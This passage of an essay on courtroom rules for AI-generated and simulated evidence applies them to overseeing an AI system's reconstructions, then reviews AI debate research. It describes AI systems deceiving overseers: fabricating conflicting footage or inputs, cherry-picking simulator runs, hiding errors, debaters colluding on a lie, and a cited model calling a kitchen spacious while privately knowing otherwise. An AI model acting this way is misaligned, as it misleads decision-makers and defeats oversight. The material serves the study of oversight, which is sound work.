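Judge Singas, one of the dissenters, objected that the majority had no evidence of fabrication. Under its approach, she wrote, a party might need an expert whenever the other side claimed the footage was a deepfake. Draft Rule 901(c) would prevent this by requiring the challenger to offer evidence of fabrication first. The drafters also say that a judge can exclude general demonstrations of how easy it is to fake footage, and can stop lawyers from calling footage fake without a basis.

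Even a baseless challenge to footage can take a lot of work to resolve. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man who had sued a Las Vegas casino after a fight with its guards claimed that a 2.44-second jolt in the surveillance footage proved that someone had inserted fake speech. The police supplied a sworn statement, the casino supplied an expert's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim.

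An AI system could use images alone to exploit doubts about whether footage is authentic. If a real traffic camera shows fire on the eastern road, the system could supply several conflicting clips in the same style, and a commander who can't tell which is genuine might ignore them all. Giving the commander direct access to the camera would solve this.

### Why an honest label is enough

An AI reconstruction openly presented as synthetic easily passes the test of authenticity. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute, which advise judges on AI, distinguish "acknowledged" AI evidence, such as an accident reconstruction that everyone knows is AI-generated, from "unacknowledged" AI evidence, meaning deepfakes. Draft Rule 901(c) addresses unacknowledged evidence. When Shapiro asked whether defendants could use it to exclude images that prosecutors themselves describe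 as AI-made, Capra said no, because nobody would be claiming the images were anything else.

The maker of the slow and fast films of the 30-metre skid can truthfully testify that each is the simulator's output for the stated friction. Both films are therefore authentic, although at most one can show the driver's true speed. Authentication shows only that nobody has swapped or altered the films since the simulator produced them.

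Rule 901(b) mentions processes that give accurate results, so a party who authenticates a simulation that way has to address its accuracy. But the standard of proof is still low. In the notes to a separate draft, Rule 707, the committee says that the threshold for authenticity is significantly lower than the one for reliability, and that authentic evidence may still be unreliable.

What the test requires depends on how the footage is labeled. Generated footage of an open road is authentic if the AI system labels it a prediction, but it becomes a fabrication if the system presents it as this afternoon's view from the traffic camera. The Horcasitas video included a disclosure that it was AI-made, and the appeals court objected instead to the claim about whose views it represented.

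Authenticity matters most for the data behind a reconstruction, because an AI system that invents a weather-station reading can make even an accurate simulator illustrate the system's own conclusion.

| What the AI system submits | What makes it authentic | What it may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fire simulation, labelled as one | It is the output of the stated program and inputs | The inputs, the program, or both |
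| A wind reading from a weather station | The station recorded that value at that time | The wind elsewhere, or a faulty sensor |
| Footage from a traffic camera | The camera recorded it at that time | Anything out of view or staged for the camera |

### Signed recordings and file histories

If the overseer can't tell whether a clip is genuine by looking at it, they have to rely on its history. Ordinary metadata helps only against careless fakers, because anyone with the right software can rewrite it. For example, the *Mendones* plaintiffs could have changed "iPhone 6" in their metadata to a newer model.

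A digital signature is much harder to forge. A camera that signs its recordings stores a secret number, called a private key, in a protected chip. When it finishes a recording, it calculates a hash, a short string of digits that depends on every part of the file, and uses the key to sign it:

signature = Sign(private key, hash(video, time, camera identity))

Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that camera's private key and fits that exact file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so the check fails. One article in the committee's agenda book suggests that courts could require recording devices to sign their output this way.

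Signatures can also record later changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, maintains a standard called C2PA for attaching a signed history to a file. If an editor shortens a clip, the editing program can add a signed entry that records the cut. The overseer can then ask for the longer original, since cutting a real recording can mislead as much as faking one.

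Watermarks mark synthetic files, whereas signatures mark genuine ones. A faker only has to remove a watermark, which NewsGuard did with a free tool, rather than forge a signature. Anderson told the committee that each company uses its own watermarking system, so no universal check exists. A missing signature is also weak evidence that a file is fake, because many ordinary cameras do not sign their recordings and a website may strip a file's history during upload.

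A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since the camera signed it, but not that the scene was real. A signing camera pointed at a screen will produce a recording of a deepfake with a valid signature. If a thief swaps the diamond in the vault for a replica, the camera will sign its footage of the replica too. Anyone who steals the private key, or takes control of the software that decides what to sign, can also give a fabricated file a valid signature.

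The AI system therefore must not be able to use the keys or alter the instruments. The overseer should take readings directly from each instrument and check that the simulator used the same values. If the weather station's signed record shows a wind of 40 km/h but the simulation used 15, the commander can reject the film without watching it. But if the station sits in a sheltered valley, its signed record might correctly show 15 km/h while the wind on the ridge blows at 40, and no check of the file's history would reveal the difference.

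## Unreliable simulations and disputes between experts

A fire simulation can be wrong even when its wind data is genuine, so courts also test an exhibit's reliability. They ask whether the process that produced it tends to give correct results when used as it was in the case. For example, a simulator that predicts grass fires well may be unreliable in a pine forest.

### What Rule 702 asks of a simulation

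Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, also covers testimony based on a simulation. The side offering the expert must show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable principles and methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Furman explains that rulemakers wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule's text in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to juries.

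Sufficient data for a simulation of the eastern road would include the wind and the dryness of nearby vegetation. A reliable method would use equations that describe how fire spreads through vegetation. Even with both, the operator could apply the method incorrectly by entering the wind speed in miles per hour when the program requires kilometres per hour.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for judging whether an expert's method is reliable. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it in print, how often it errs, whether any standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single answer is decisive. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony to cover engineers and other technical experts, which includes people who reconstruct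 crashes. Some states, including Washington, still rely on general acceptance, the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923).

A known error rate is one of these factors, but a single figure can leave out what a commander needs to know. Suppose developers test a fire simulator on 200 past fires, of which 160 left a road open and 40 closed it. The simulator gets 152 of the open roads and 28 of the closed ones right. Its overall error rate is 10 per cent, but it missed 12 of the 40 closures, or 30 per cent. When it predicts an open road, it is wrong 12 times in 164, or about 7 per cent. In a windier season, when half of all fires close the road, the same simulator would be wrong in 24 per cent of its predictions of an open road.

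A judge who considers the requirements of Rule 702 one at a time could also admit a simulation that is probably flawed. If the data, the method and the application each have a 70 per cent chance of being sound, and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are sound is only about 34 per cent. An overseer should therefore ask how likely it is that all the parts are sound together.

Rule 901(b)(9), the part of the authenticity rule that covers processes, requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the process accurate. Testimony from a technician who had seen the fire program give the right answers on its maker's test cases might be enough. Under Rule 702, the judge would want to know whether those test cases resembled this fire.

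### Sharpened video in *State v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka shot three people dead at a bar in Washington state in 2021. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had tried to calm a confrontation, then fired in self-defence and killed his opponent and two bystanders unintentionally. About ten seconds of iPhone footage of the shooting was already in evidence. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defence also wanted to show a sharper version, because the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur.

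The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had made the enhanced video with two commercial programs, which Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* identifies as Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. He assumed that the software would make edges clearer without changing what the video showed. But the enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. If a blurred hand filled 60 pixels in the phone footage, it would fill about 960 in the enhanced video, and the software would have to supply at least 900 of them.

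The prosecution's expert, a forensic video analyst named Fredericks, preferred a much simpler way to enlarge an image, called nearest neighbour, which copies each original pixel into a block of identical ones. The result looks crude, but Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka* reports from the ruling that it is less likely to mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded. If a hand looks blocky, jurors can tell that they can't see whether it holds a gun. A trained program might draw fingers, or a gun, because similar shapes in its training footage had them.

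Racherbaeumer could not say what footage the program had learned from or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its workings were opaque. Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video in March 2024. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that, for the *Frye* test, the judge considered whether forensic video analysts had accepted the program, which they had not, rather than how widely film-makers use such tools, as the defence had stressed. He also feared a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the program, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

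The ruling does not show that the enhanced video was wrong. An analyst could have measured how often the program invents things. The analyst could use a good camera to film people holding guns, phones or nothing, degrade the footage until it looked like the iPhone video, enhance it, and count how often the program put the wrong object in someone's hand. A low error rate would have been a better argument for the video than the software's popularity. An overseer could run the same kind of test on any AI system that fills in missing detail.

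### Crash software in *State v. Sipin*

The same state's courts had already considered a program that engineers did accept, but for a different purpose. In *State v. Sipin* (2005), prosecutors charged Sipin with vehicular homicide, and the dispute was over who had been driving. The prosecution's expert used PC-Crash, which simulates how vehicles move in collisions, to show how the people inside the car had moved during a series of impacts. If the simulated bodies ended up where the real ones had, that would suggest where each person had been sitting.

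The prosecution assumed that PC-Crash, a program good at simulating how cars move, could also simulate how the people inside them move through several impacts. The defence disputed that, and the Washington Court of Appeals overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not shown that the relevant specialists accepted PC-Crash for predicting how occupants move in a crash with multiple collisions.

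Successive impacts are hard to simulate because errors carry over from one to the next. If the first impact throws a passenger across the cabin at 3 metres per second and the program mistimes the second by a tenth of a second, the simulated passenger is 30 centimetres out of place when the second impact happens. That impact then hits the body from a different angle and sends it somewhere else. A film of the result would look as convincing as a film of a single collision between two cars, for which the software had much better support.

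Asking whether a simulator is "validated" is therefore too vague. An AI system that relies on a respected fire program may be using it for a slope, wind speed or forest type that nobody has tested it on, and viewers cannot tell this from the footage.

### Rival reconstructions at Karen Read's trial

In January 2022 Karen Read and two other women found her boyfriend, a Boston police officer named John O'Keefe, lying in the snow outside a house in Canton, Massachusetts. He died. Prosecutors said Read had been drunk when she dropped him off a few hours earlier, and had reversed her Lexus SUV into him. The defence said there had been no collision. A first jury could not agree on a verdict in 2024, and prosecutors tried her again in the spring of 2025.

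Both sides relied on physical tests. Judson Welcher, the prosecution's crash expert, put on clothes like O'Keefe's, covered the tail light of a matching Lexus in paint and let the car back into him. The paint marked his arm where O'Keefe had wounds. On cross-examination, the defense pointed out that the car was moving at only about 2 miles per hour. A test slower than walking pace can show where a tail light would touch a man of that height, but not whether a much faster impact would shatter the light or cause cuts like O'Keefe's.

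For the defence, Daniel Wolfe of the engineering firm ARCCA tested impacts between a Lexus tail light and a crash dummy's arm at several higher speeds. He testified that the resulting damage did not match the damage to Read's car. His colleague Andrew Rentschler, an injury specialist, said that O'Keefe's wounds did not fit a collision either. The prosecutor showed in cross-examining Wolfe that the dummy's arm was lighter than O'Keefe's. A heavier arm would strike the light harder at the same speed. Each expert had used realistic conditions for one part of the event and unrealistic conditions for another.

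The experts also disagreed about a few seconds in the timeline. The car's data showed it accelerating in reverse, and the prosecution wanted to place O'Keefe's last use of his phone just before he was hit. Shanon Burgess, a digital analyst for the prosecution, concluded that the clocks in the car and the phone differed by 21 to 29 seconds. Matthew DiSogra, testifying for the defence, examined the possible alignments of the two records. In most of them, O'Keefe locked his phone after the reversing had ended, so the reversing car could hardly have left him unconscious. These alignments are a practical example of an admissible set. An animator would have had to pick one, and the choice could decide whether the film showed a possible crime.

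Cross-examination also revealed that Burgess lacked a bachelor's degree listed in his professional biography. This was a fair reason to trust him less, but it was irrelevant to the clocks.

In June 2025 the jury acquitted Read of murder, manslaughter and leaving the scene, and convicted her of drunk driving. The verdict doesn't reveal which expert the jurors believed, because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror who thought Welcher was only probably right still had to acquit.

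### The May 2026 draft of Rule 707

Welcher, Wolfe and Racherbaeumer all had to answer questions. Rule 702 applies if an expert relies on an AI system's output, but it is unclear whether it applies if a party offers the output directly or through a witness who only ran the system. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap and published a first version in August 2025. Mondaq's *AI in the Courtroom* lists a video reconstruction made entirely by AI as one kind of evidence that raises this problem.

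In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" evidence instead of "machine-generated" evidence, a term most commenters thought too broad. The draft repeats the requirements of Rule 702. The side offering the output must give reasonable notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee preferred this to a version that always required an expert to establish reliability, and to a stricter one that also required the expert to testify at trial.

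The accompanying note suggests what a judge should consider. Its questions would suit an overseer just as well.

| Subject in the committee's note | What the commander could ask about a film of the eastern road |
|---|---|
| Inputs and training data | Did the system learn from fires in this kind of forest? |
| Validation | How often has it been right in winds this strong? |
| Records and reproducibility | Does it keep every run, and can someone else produce the same result? |
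| Independent access | Have outsiders tested it, and can a critic test it now? |
| Explanation | Is there as much information about its method as a human expert would have to disclose? |

The overseer would need the inputs, the original random noise and the exact version of the generator to reproduce a generated video. A reproducible video can still be wrong, because a faulty program will make the same mistake every time. But reproducibility lets a critic find the mistake and show it to someone else.

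Under the note, if nobody can explain a system, a judge should usually find that its methods have not been shown to be reliable, unless validation studies establish a low error rate. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) had already allowed this exception, and the redraft adds that an expert should present the proof.

How many tests would be enough? If a simulator gives a wrong answer in a fraction e of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a mistake is

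(1 − e)ⁿ

A simulator that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has about a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. Thirty clean tests are therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 10 per cent, but similar evidence that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300. The tests must also resemble the case at hand, and few places have had 300 fires like the one the commander faces.

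### Objections and delay

The committee received 59 written comments on the original draft by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) opposes the rule. It praises the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argues that the text would admit more of it, because describing how to offer AI output without an expert might encourage parties to do so. In its note, the committee denies intending to encourage this and predicts that the standards will ordinarily be impossible to meet without an expert.

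The Department of Justice had the opposite objection. Its representative, Shapiro, said the department would rather have no Rule 707, because parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts and judges could already demand an expert if they needed one. She also worried that the rule would cover technologies that courts use every day. The definition does seem broad, since it covers any machine-based system that can make predictions for objectives set by people, which could include an ordinary physics simulator with no learned parts.

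Nicole Owens, speaking for the federal public defenders, objected that defenders were already seeing such evidence. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but using an AI tool to search the copy for patterns and infer who is connected to whom is expert work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could now admit such analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

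Testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) raised a different complaint, that Rule 702 describes human experts, so judges would have to translate its vocabulary for machines. Capra, the committee's drafter, answered that separate standards would be worse, because an expert's testimony about an AI result would then have to satisfy two sets of rules at once. His answer is persuasive for trials, but an overseer doesn't have to reconcile two sets of rules and can write tests specifically for simulators.

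The committee put off the decision until the autumn so that technical experts could comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) already put the earliest date for any version to take effect more than three years away. Law360 reports that officials are now close to shelving the project, which has stalled over the burden on lawyers, the speed of the technology and how to define AI.

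### What can replace cross-examination

Even a reliable system can't be cross-examined. The committee admits in its note that this "inability to cross-examine is a concern" and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. General warnings like this tend not to work. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the committee to discuss whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial with no expert to question.

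The note also mentions stronger remedies. The other side could present its own data and experts, or show that the system has produced contradictory outputs. The second remedy resembles Rule 806, under which a party may attack the credibility of an absent person whose words are in evidence. If an AI system produced a film at two o'clock showing the eastern road open, and another at three from the same inputs showing it closed, the commander should know about both.

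Someone with access to the simulator can change an assumption and run it again, whereas a lawyer questioning an expert can only get an estimate of how the change would have affected the conclusion. Suppose the first film shows the fire reaching the road at 4:40 in a wind of 20 km/h, and further runs show it arriving ten minutes earlier for each extra kilometre per hour. The commander now knows that the road will be open at four only if the wind stays below 24 km/h. That is more useful than the original film and probably more exact than anything an expert would say under questioning.

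Reruns can't reveal what the program leaves out, though. If it has no equation for burning embers that fly ahead of the fire, no choice of wind will make embers land on the road. A fire scientist might admit this if asked what the model ignores. With a simulator, the overseer would have to find the omission in the documentation, or notice that past fires crossed roads sooner than the program predicted. Similarly, questioning in *Puloka* revealed that the witness did not know how the software worked, which no rerun would have shown.

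If the overseer questioned the AI system, the system would again be arguing in words, which the visual restriction forbids. A human go-between is only a partial solution, because a witness can explain only reasoning that he or she understands. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, from September 2026, concerns an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit who had used ChatGPT to help write his report.

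Draft rules in Ontario rely on disclosure. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to support its validity and reliability. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the rules, says that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, for example, produces a different answer from asking it to compare the worker's lack of productivity. Because prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, the rules would not automatically require a party to disclose them, but a judge could exclude the evidence if the party kept them secret.

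An overseer has good reason to demand the prompt behind every reconstruction. "Show the eastern road at four o'clock" and "Show cars leaving safely by the eastern road at four o'clock" may produce very different footage, and only the first leaves the outcome open. An AI system has no lawyer's privilege that would justify withholding the prompt.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the rule against hearsay to AI statements. That rule generally stops a witness from repeating what someone else said outside court. In the abstract of his article, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), Bellin argues that the rule already handles "the most complex machines of all", other people. A police officer who testified that ChatGPT had identified the culprit would face the same obstacle as one who repeated a neighbour's accusation. The rule's existing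 exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit.

The committee had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit, since its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination. Bellin's approach has the advantage of treating the output as somebody's claim. It might also apply to pictures, because federal law already counts a gesture as a statement when a person means it as an assertion. An AI system that answers "Will the road stay open?" with a film of moving traffic has asserted, without words, that the road will stay open.

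### When two simulations disagree

A jury may learn nothing from two opposing simulations, because each side can look for an expert whose method favours it. If a claim is false and each expert has a 20 per cent chance of supporting it, a party that approaches ten independent experts has an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one who will. An AI system with access to ten fire simulation programs could search for a favourable result in the same way, and much faster.

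A second expert doesn't necessarily help jurors see what is wrong with the first expert's testimony either. In mock-trial research published in 2008 by the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera, testimony from an opposing expert made people more sceptical of the first expert whether or not the first expert's research was sound. That scepticism protects jurors from bad simulations but also makes good ones less useful.

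A court can reach a decision without settling the experts' dispute, because the law determines who loses when the evidence is balanced. The prosecution loses in a criminal trial, and the side that brought the claim loses in most civil cases. The Read jurors did not have to work out how O'Keefe died. An overseer has no such rule unless someone writes one beforehand. The commander's rule could be that nobody uses the eastern road unless the evidence that it will stay open is clearly stronger than the evidence that it will close.

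Sometimes the overseer can do better by finding out why two simulations give different results. One program might show the road open with a wind of 15 km/h, while another shows it closed with a wind of 30. If both show it open at 15 and closed at 30, the dispute is over the wind speed rather than how the fire spreads, and a reading from the ridge could settle it. If the programs still give different results with the same inputs, the next step is to run both on past fires in similar country and see which was right more often. The commander may not have time for that before four o'clock, in which case the rule about the road applies.

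## Testing an AI's reconstruction with an opponent

When two simulations disagree, someone has to find the input or equation that caused the difference. In a trial, lawyers and opposing experts do this because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The incident commander has no opposing expert and may not know enough about fire to question a film of the eastern road, but a second AI system could question it.

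### Debate and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

In their example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places, because each debater raises only the point most likely to defeat the other's last one.

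The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise. The opponent needs to find only one flaw, but also has to make the judge see it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran between people, mostly over simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater defending a wrong answer could build a long, complicated argument to which the honest side had no short reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

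In theory, a debate between perfect debaters, with a judge who can check simple steps, can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation took. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research should focus on what systems can learn, because showing that a debate could certify an answer doesn't establish this.

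Simulations suit debate because they consist of steps. Suppose an AI system's film of the fire covers two hours in steps of one second, and the opponent says the last frame is wrong. The system gives the fire's position after one hour. The opponent says which hour contains the error, the system gives the fire's position halfway through that hour, and they keep halving the interval. After 13 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the overseer can check without running the other 7,199.

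Irving and colleagues point out that this method fails when the simulation involves chance. Suppose 50 burning embers blow towards the road, and each has a 90 per cent chance of landing harmlessly. A film in which all 50 land harmlessly looks plausible at every step, but that outcome has only about a 1 in 200 chance. An overseer who runs the simulator can prevent this by choosing the random numbers that drive it.

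### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. They trained it on randomly chosen pixels from the pen strokes, and it classified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly from six pixels and 48.2 per cent from four.

In the debate, one player named the true digit and the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before each move. An image counted as a win for the honest player only if that player beat all nine possible wrong digits.

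| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change the lie | Honest wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit produced most of the improvement with four pixels and about half of it with six. Once the liar has said "8", the honest player can look for the pixel that counts most against an 8. An overseer should therefore have the AI system state its claim and inputs before the opponent replies, and should not let the system change them afterward.

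The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect the reason is that players could reveal only pixels from the pen strokes, so the honest player could not show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line. The visual restriction would handicap an opponent in a similar way, because no film can show that a wind reading has no source.

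### Why a true pixel differs from a new picture

Neither player in this game can lie about a pixel. A dishonest player can choose misleading pixels, but the opponent can answer with others from the same image. Irving and colleagues say that debate works only if the evidence revealed cannot be a lie. For example, two people can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

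An AI system's reconstruction has no original image to check it against. If the system generates a film of a clear road and the opponent generates one of a burning road, the commander has no way to tell which is accurate. The equivalent of a true pixel would be a reading directly from a weather station, or the output of a simulator that the overseer controls.

Irving and colleagues also built a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. The debaters can talk, draw rectangles on a blank background, and each reveal one pixel. In their example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow their disagreement to a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

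In informal play, people who knew the game found lying extremely difficult. Each side could reveal only one pixel, yet the players argued almost entirely through verbal claims. If a debater makes a false claim about a pixel's colour, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounts to accepting it.

### Debates over real images

In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) tested the opposite of the visual restriction by giving the judge only words. Two models that could see an image debated a question about it, and a language model that could not see the image judged the debate. Each debater defended the answer it had given, so the two debated only when they disagreed. For comparison, the judge also questioned a single model about its answer, a setup called consultancy.

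On the disputed questions involving Molmo-O, the weakest of the four models tested, Molmo-O alone was right 30.7 per cent of the time. The judge was right 46.5 per cent of the time after consultancy and 59.3 per cent after debate. For Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest model, the corresponding figures were 55.0, 59.9 and 60.5 per cent. Adding an opponent thus raised the judge's accuracy by 12.8 percentage points when the adviser was weak but only 0.6 points when it was strong, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to oversee very capable systems.

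Consultancy is like having an overseer watch one system's films with nobody to object. In the experiment, every model except Qwen2.5-VL convinced the judge much more often than it was right. Debate reduced this problem, but Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model can still win by describing things that aren't in the image.

In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues had debaters argue over whether another model had deceived a user, and made them support their arguments with the image itself. In one example, a user who cares about space asks for a description of a kitchen in a photograph. In its private reasoning, the model notes that a wide-angle lens hides the room's true size, but it tells the user that the kitchen is very spacious. One debater argues that the answer is deceptive and the other that it is not. They can zoom in, mark regions or estimate distances, and a judge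 that also has the photograph decides between them.

The table shows how often the verdict matched human experts' labels, which independent raters agreed with 85 per cent of the time.

| Model | Judging alone | Debate in words | Debate with image evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

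Debate with image evidence worked better than debate in words for all four models. Fang and colleagues argue that deceiving someone about an image takes more evidence than being honest about it, because a deceptive debater has to explain away whatever in the picture contradicts their claim. That is plausible for a photograph that neither side can alter. A system that makes its own footage doesn't have to explain away contradictions, because it can render as much matching evidence as it needs.

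### When debate did not help

A second task, judging the safety of answers, depended less on the images. For two of the four models, debate in words did better on this task than debate with image evidence. Adding debaters helped only up to a point. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B and three rounds of debate, accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with five debaters to 75.2 per cent with six.

In *DREAM*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on ordinary questions about images, using three much smaller models. It did worse on average than simply asking one model for an answer. Accuracy fell from 33.5 to 26.5 per cent for one model, from 45.2 to 41.4 for another and from 49.7 to 46.4 for the third. They blame the method's fixed image resolution, which makes it hard to combine close detail with the whole scene.

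The problem isn't limited to one method. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a form of debate in which one agent has to challenge the other. For three of five models, it scored lower on image tasks than a single model answering directly. Methods in which agents worked towards agreement usually did better but also had problems. In 65 of 100 failed debates the researchers examined, the agents had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer during the debate, but the final step missed it.

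Debaters can also give up a correct answer under pressure from the rest of the group. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how uncertain each model was in every round, and restored its earlier answer if its uncertainty had risen sharply by the end. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 48.9 to 50.2 per cent. As a simpler precaution, an overseer can record what each system concludes before it sees the other's case.

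How much a debate helps also depends on who judges it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate improved people's judgments, especially when they began with low confidence, but had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance. A commander too busy to judge shouldn't assume that a cheap AI model can do it instead.

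*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises research that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method failed more often as the system grew stronger.

### A procedure for checking a reconstruction

These experiments suggest giving the opponent something firmer than arguments to work with. The overseer could require the following steps before relying on a film.

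| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system commits to a claim and discloses its inputs, code and prompts | A story that changes later, or a value with no source | A false value with a plausible source, or a danger left out of the scene |
| The overseer runs the simulator | Altered footage, or code that does not produce the film | Wrong equations and badly chosen inputs |
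| An opponent reruns it with other inputs from the admissible set | A film chosen because it looks favourable | Anything the simulator ignores, or a range that is too narrow |
| The overseer compares predictions with measurements that the system has not seen | Errors in the inputs or equations that affect those measurements | Later changes, tampered sensors, and dangers that no instrument measures |
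| The overseer marks every detail that has no support | Invented details that viewers would otherwise trust | Details that the system falsely described as measured |

In the simulation, the fire reaches the eastern road at 4:40 if the wind is 20 km/h, but before 4:00 if it is above 24. Suppose it is 2:00, the forecast is for winds of 18 to 28 km/h, and the system discloses that it assumed 20. The commander's own run matches the system's film, but when the opponent tries 26, the fire arrives at 3:40.

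A measurement could settle how strong the wind is near the fire, which neither film does. Suppose a heat sensor stands a quarter of the way from the fire to the road, and neither AI system can read or alter it. If the fire advances steadily, it should reach the sensor at 2:40 in a wind of 20 km/h and at 2:25 in a wind of 26 km/h. If the sensor detects fire before 2:30, the commander should expect the road to close before 4:00. In a wind of 26 km/h, the sensor would detect the fire 75 minutes before the road closed.

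The sensor also partly tests the equations, because a fire that spreads faster than the simulator predicts will reach the sensor early, whatever the wind. But it can't warn of a wind that strengthens at three or a bridge that has already weakened.

The opponent needs testing too, since its finding no mistakes is reassuring only if it would have noticed one. *Multi-Agent Undercover Gaming* describes how researchers can alter the images that AI agents are discussing and see which agents notice. An overseer could similarly plant errors in practice films, such as a wind speed in the wrong units, and count how many the opponent finds. An opponent that misses half of the planted errors probably misses many real ones, especially since a deceptive system may hide its errors more carefully than the overseer did.

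### Where the courtroom comparison fails

A witness who lies under oath risks prison. Developers can penalise an AI system for lying, but only when someone detects the lie. If one lie in twenty is detected, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain from a successful lie. Training with such penalties might also teach the system to tell lies that are harder to detect.

An overseer has one advantage over a court, which seldom learns what happened. By four o'clock the commander will know whether the road stayed open, and can keep a record of which AI system was right. This record helps with frequent, short-term predictions, but if a plan's harms would take thirty years to appear, the overseer can't build such a record in time.

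Lawyers have to argue for their own side, but in the debates that Irving and colleagues propose, both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. An opponent that checks reconstructions should likewise be free to say that it found nothing wrong. If it always objects, the overseer may become sceptical of good and bad reconstructions alike, as mock jurors did when they heard from an opposing expert.

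Such honesty is hard to reward, though. Irving and colleagues warn that if designers reward both systems whenever both seem honest, the two could agree on the same lie. When the outcome later becomes known, designers can avoid that problem by scoring the opponent against it.

Equal resources are easier to arrange for AI systems than for people, because an overseer can run two copies of the same model. Michael Serge's entire defence budget, by contrast, was no larger than the cost of the prosecution's film. Equality matters because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Adhikari and Lapata found that results got worse when one debater was far more accurate than the other.

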